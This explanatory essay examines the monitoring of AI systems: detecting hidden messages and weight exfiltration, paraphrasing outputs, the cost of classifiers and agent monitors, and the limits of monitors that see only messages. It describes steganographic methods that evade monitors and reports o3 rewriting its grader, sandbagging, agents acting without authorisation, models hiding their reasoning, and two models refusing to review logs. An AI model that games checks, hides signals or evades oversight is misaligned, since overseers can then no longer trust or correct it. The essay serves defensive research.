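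They also disagree when nothing is wrong, because tiny differences in arithmetic can change the winner when two totals are nearly equal. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found such mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, depending on the model, but in 41% to 87% of whole responses. An attacker can hide among these mismatches by swapping tokens only when the totals are close.

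Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for one 30-billion-parameter model, their check would reduce the information an attacker could otherwise leak to less than 0.5%, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200. They give the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a large difference for a service that checks millions of responses.

The 2025 check came with no rule for combining evidence from many responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied it by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This flagged at least 98% of innocent streams of 250 responses. The check also missed every attack by a sender who did not know the seed.

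Their own method keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each response, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the response contains a mismatch that was not a close call and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often innocent responses contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious response multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other response halves it. For an innocent server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If half the responses are suspicious, the score reaches about 430 after a dozen.

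The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. An innocent server has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching that score, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in estimating q brings the total false-alarm limit to 1%. This limit holds only while the prompts and the equipment stay like those used to estimate q.

In tests on four models, the method caught every attack by a sender who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. A sender who knew the seed was harder to catch. On one model, a leak of 0.03 bits per token went undetected for all 250 responses. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400, or roughly 30 responses as long as those in the test.

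Recomputation would also block the exact hiding described earlier, in which a sender controls the random choice of each token, as long as the sender can't choose the seed. It does not help if the message comes from the model itself, because it only checks that the model produced the answer. Suppose a model has learned to write "however" whenever a patient has a certain disease. The trusted copy has the same weights and gets the same prompt, so it also writes "however", and the two answers match. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme offers no defence when leaking is the model's intended behaviour.

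### What rewriting damages, and what it can't reach

Rewriting every output is clearly the better policy for invisible characters, stray spaces and the order of data fields, because honest users lose nothing. Rewriting the wording is harder to justify. Dimgba and Williams compared 16 innocent answers with their rewritten versions and found an average similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical. They point out that such a score can't show whether rewriting preserved facts, working code or the user's instructions. The same small model did both the rewriting and the scoring.

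Code is the riskiest thing to paraphrase, since one wrong character can break a program. A tool that follows fixed rules is safer. It can reformat a program, rename its variables and delete its comments without changing what the program does, and the overseer can run the same tests before and after. Deleting comments does make the program harder for people to maintain. An overseer can't paraphrase exact figures but can round them, though an engineer may need digits that a chemist doesn't.

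Rewriting can remove nuance, and this loss is easy to overlook. A doctor may treat a patient differently depending on whether the AI wrote "probably" or "possibly". A rewriter that always chose "probably" would remove one bit of a possible hidden message, but also part of the meaning of an honest answer. This hardly matters in a casual summary, but for a diagnosis the overseer may do better to leave the wording alone, limit who sees it, and look for patterns across the original outputs.

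Even a perfect rewriter would remove only the AI's choices of form, such as wording and order. If the censors had paraphrased Velvalee Dickinson's letters, the new versions would still have mentioned three damaged dolls. Suppose someone asks an AI for three causes of a war and there are ten equally good ones. The AI can hide 6.9 bits in its choice among the 120 possible sets of three, and another 2.6 bits in its choice among the six ways to order them. A rewriter can put the causes in date order and standardise every sentence, but it can't change which three the AI chose without giving a different answer. The overseer could ask for all ten and have a program pick three at random, but the AI would still have decided which ten to list.

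## What does monitoring cost at the volumes AI systems now produce?

Rewriting an answer doesn't change its content, so someone or something still has to judge that content. AI agents now write far more than people can read. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts of their work, often millions of tokens long.

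Suppose a busy agent produces one million tokens a day, or about 750,000 English words at an average of three-quarters of a word per token. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so one agent would need about six full-time readers. Ten thousand agents would need 62,500, more than four times the staff of the US Office of Censorship at its peak. They would need about 370,000 if the readers worked at the speed of the American manual's postal examiners, who had to check each letter as well as read it.

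The daily rate is an assumption, because a transcript may cover more or less than a day. But even at a tenth of that rate, ten thousand agents would produce enough text to occupy more than 6,000 readers.

METR used AI for most of the reading. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, one person would have needed about 32 years to read them once. At METR's final limit of 400 million tokens a minute, models could have read them in just over three minutes. METR spent roughly $400,000 on its analyses, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, investigating ten thousand agents that each wrote one transcript a day would cost $3 million a day.

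The investigators warned that their analysis agents might have made errors nobody caught, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They also had no safeguards against analysis agents deceiving them.

### Cheap checks first

Routine monitoring has to cost much less than an investigation. One approach is to train a classifier, a model that scores text for a particular kind of content. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of these classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

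*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's successor. The earlier system checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in light of the question. For example, an answer about "food flavorings" looks innocent unless the monitor also reads the question, which used the phrase to mean something else. A classifier that read both together was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

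The researchers recovered the cost by checking in stages. A small classifier screens everything and sends only doubtful cases to a larger one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and e is the share of cases that go on to the larger one, the average cost is

c₁ + e·c₂.

In the two-stage version, the small first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of sending everything to the large classifier. The small classifier accounted for more than three-quarters of that, so any further saving had to come mainly from the first stage.

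The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the model being guarded. The model already computes this activity to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

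| System | Computing cost (earlier type = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One check of both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final version requires about 1% more computation. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but that is a less fair comparison because the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on a small sample. The false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, and it may be lower, because some of the refused requests were probably real attacks.

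In a month's trial, the final version's first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, a larger classifier. At a million exchanges a day, the classifier would check 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. If a person took six minutes over each case, reviewing the refusals would take about six people, while reviewing everything the probe flagged would take nearly 700. So many false alarms from the probe are workable only because another model checks them.

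A staged system can still miss whatever its first stage misses. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final version and found only one serious weakness, but they were trying to extract openly harmful answers. There is no particular reason to expect a probe trained to recognise weapons information to detect a message hidden in a choice of synonyms.

### Watching agents at OpenAI

Agents take more computing to monitor, because the monitor has to judge whether a long series of actions was authorised. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing the monitored models use, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, monitoring ten thousand agents takes about as much computing as running two thousand more.

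OpenAI also checks in stages. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response: probes, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. In the August description, the probes run on every token, and the later stages examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

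OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds would make 360 calls in that hour. OpenAI's reviewers are therefore often in a worse position than the telephone censor, who could cut the line during a call.

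OpenAI expanded its monitoring quickly during 2026. It had concentrated on agents used inside the company and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but had not covered every run that used tools. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of the newer GPT-6 Astra with tools. In September it extended this to outside customers' use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost" (*Safety overview*, 2026). By late October it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

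Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found a number of weaknesses in the system as it stood in July.

Reviewing unread records later can also be expensive. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reported that OpenAI was spending half a million dollars a day to investigate 50 petabytes of data after unauthorised activity by its agents. If all of it were plain text, that would be about 12 billion transcripts of a million tokens each, though much of the data is probably not text.

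Models that review whole transcripts still make many mistakes. Hall and Thompson tested five of them on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best model caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task to score well) and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). If ten thousand agents each wrote one transcript and ten of them were sandbagging, that model would catch about eight of the ten and wrongly flag about 500 others. Reading those 500 transcripts in full would occupy more than 3,000 people for a day.

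Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but an overseer should still check that a model's safeguards don't stop it from monitoring.

They conclude that such reviewers are not yet good enough where almost every case matters, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If F is the share of transcripts flagged, s the share of bad ones that the reviewer catches and f its false-positive rate, the share that are really bad is

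(F − f) / (s − f).

If a reviewer flags 80% of bad transcripts (s) and 5% of good ones (f), an overall flag rate of 5.75% implies that 1% of transcripts are bad. This estimate is sensitive to f. If f were actually 4%, the same flag rate would imply that 2.3% are bad.

### Proofs and research proposals

When a computer can settle whether an output is correct, the output's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten words a line, one person would need more than 1,400 working days just to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann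 Hypothesis* (2026).

They could do this because checking a proof in Lean does not require understanding it. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the theorem's statement means what it should and that the proof doesn't rely on improper assumptions, but they don't have to follow 17 million lines of argument.

A valid proof can still hide a message, because its author chooses the names, the order of independent steps and often the route to a result, and the kernel accepts any valid choice. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original 17 million. If an AI had one free yes-or-no choice in every hundred lines of the original, it could hide 170,000 bits, enough for more than 600 encryption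 keys of 256 bits.

Overseers can avoid this by keeping the proof inside the box and releasing only the checker's verdict. They write the statement to be proved themselves and announce at a fixed time whether the checker has accepted a proof. The AI can still fail on purpose, so each verdict carries up to one bit, but the AI can no longer use the proof's length or wording to send a message out.

With this method, mathematicians would learn that the theorem is true but not why. The overseers must also trust the checker, since a bug could let the AI pass a false proof or take control of the checker itself. And the method is little use to people who need what the AI made, such as a program they want to run, and not just a verdict that it is correct.

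Research proposals are much shorter than that proof, but no program can determine whether one is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models compare 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and choose one from each. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

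Buying more readings from a model raises accuracy slowly. If the model is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it takes a majority vote of 13 readings to reach 77%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 13 readings would probably fall short of that. Three independent human experts who were each right 77% of the time would reach about 87% by majority vote, but experts are scarce and their time is expensive.

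When a contained AI proposes research, the bigger danger is that its overseers can't tell which proposals would waste a year or make a later system less safe. Being unable to read the proposals is a smaller danger.

### Reasoning that overseers can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This extra channel gives overseers more to read but can make judging much easier. Hall and Thompson describe a programming test in which OpenAI's o3 altered the function that graded it so that it would always pass. Someone who saw only the altered code would have had to work out what the change did and whether it was deliberate. In its reasoning, o3 had written that the scorer "will believe every submission is correct". Every model that reviewed the log classified the change as reward hacking.

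Visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable aid to monitoring. The AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. The institute also found that other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

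OpenAI found the same trend in its own models. GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform in tests without detection and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the model's documentation on its "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". Transformer, which reports on AI, describes a test in which researchers told models to answer one question while reasoning about something else, and only Astra succeeded.

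These tests show what a model can do when instructed to hide, not how often it would choose to. OpenAI also saw no evidence of steganography in Astra's reasoning, and suggests that the risk may be limited largely to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit may not last, because Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. If so, developers may find it hard to build a more capable model without weakening this form of oversight.

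A monitor's results also become harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may be right. But the flags would also have halved with no change in behaviour if the monitor had caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. To tell these explanations apart, an overseer needs another measure of what the monitor misses, such as how many planted cases of misbehaviour it fails to flag.

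Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told readers that monitoring visible reasoning has "no good substitute now", according to Transformer.

### What messages alone can't show

When one company's agent writes to another's, a monitor between them may see only the messages. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) asked what such a monitor can establish if it never learns which private record lies behind each message.

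Suppose an agent sends each incident report to the right department and adds a 0 or a 1 to its message. An honest agent picks the digit by flipping a coin. A leaking agent uses it to report a private fact that is equally likely to be true or false, such as whether a patient has a disease. Both agents make the same routing decisions and, if the cases are independent, send the same mix of messages. A monitor could read every message, check it against the right department, and still have no evidence of which agent it was watching.

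The researchers tested a less obvious version with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and 64 invented incident records. Each record belonged to one of 16 routes and contained administrative details that the receiver did not need, one bit of which was the secret. A public rule assigned a 0 or a 1 to every possible message. The leaking sender generated up to k ordinary messages and sent the first whose digit matched the secret. If none matched, it generated one more and sent that. When each message has an even chance of matching, the secret gets through with probability

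1 − 2^−(k+1).

With one try this is 75%, and the experiment measured 74.4%. With up to 16 tries, the receiver recovered the secret in all 8,192 test rounds. The agent still chose the right route 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for an honest agent.

Pandey and colleagues also built an exact sender, which kept the distribution of messages for each route almost unchanged and still got the secret through 97.7% of the time. The table gives the chance that each monitor scored a leaking sender's output as more suspicious than an honest sender's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

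| What the monitor used | Selecting sender | Exact sender |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, characters or improbable wording, one message | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Knowledge of the selection method, one message | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Knowledge of the selection method, 16 messages | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| The code and the true secrets, 16 messages | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pooling messages worked well against the selecting sender but did almost nothing against the exact one, as the theory of steganography predicts. Even where the result was 0.97, the monitor at its chosen threshold detected only 36 of 64 groups of leaking messages, and it wrongly flagged one of 64 honest groups. By the end of each group, the sender had already leaked 16 bits.

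A leaking agent is harder to detect when honest agents are more discreet. The prompt told the honest model not to disclose the administrative details, but 18.8% of its messages contained at least one. These slips and subtler differences in wording linked honest messages to the secret. Selection strengthened that link, and the monitor could detect the change. In the balanced case, where every message has an even chance of matching the secret, the detectable change is proportional to how much honest messages already reveal, so the monitor could detect nothing if they revealed nothing.

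A monitor given the true secrets had no difficulty, but an overseer can provide them only by giving the monitor the private records. The monitor then becomes another system that could leak those records, and a company may have promised its customers not to share them. A sender that shares a fresh random key with the receiver could evade even this monitor.

Restricting the messages was far more effective. The researchers passed each one through a program that extracted the route and sent one of 16 fixed messages, or "reject" if it found no valid route. None of the receiver's decisions changed in 57,344 comparisons, and recovery of the secret fell to 49.95%. Any decoder could learn at most about 0.028 bits per message, because the sender could now signal only by choosing a wrong route, which it did 1.4% of the time. This limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a key.

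The program costs almost nothing to run, since it requires no judgement and no access to the private records. The experiment used one small model on an invented task, and the attack requires control over which of the model's responses is sent. The 17 fixed messages are enough when the receiver needs only a route. If it needs a written account of the incident, overseers have to rely on monitors like those in the table.
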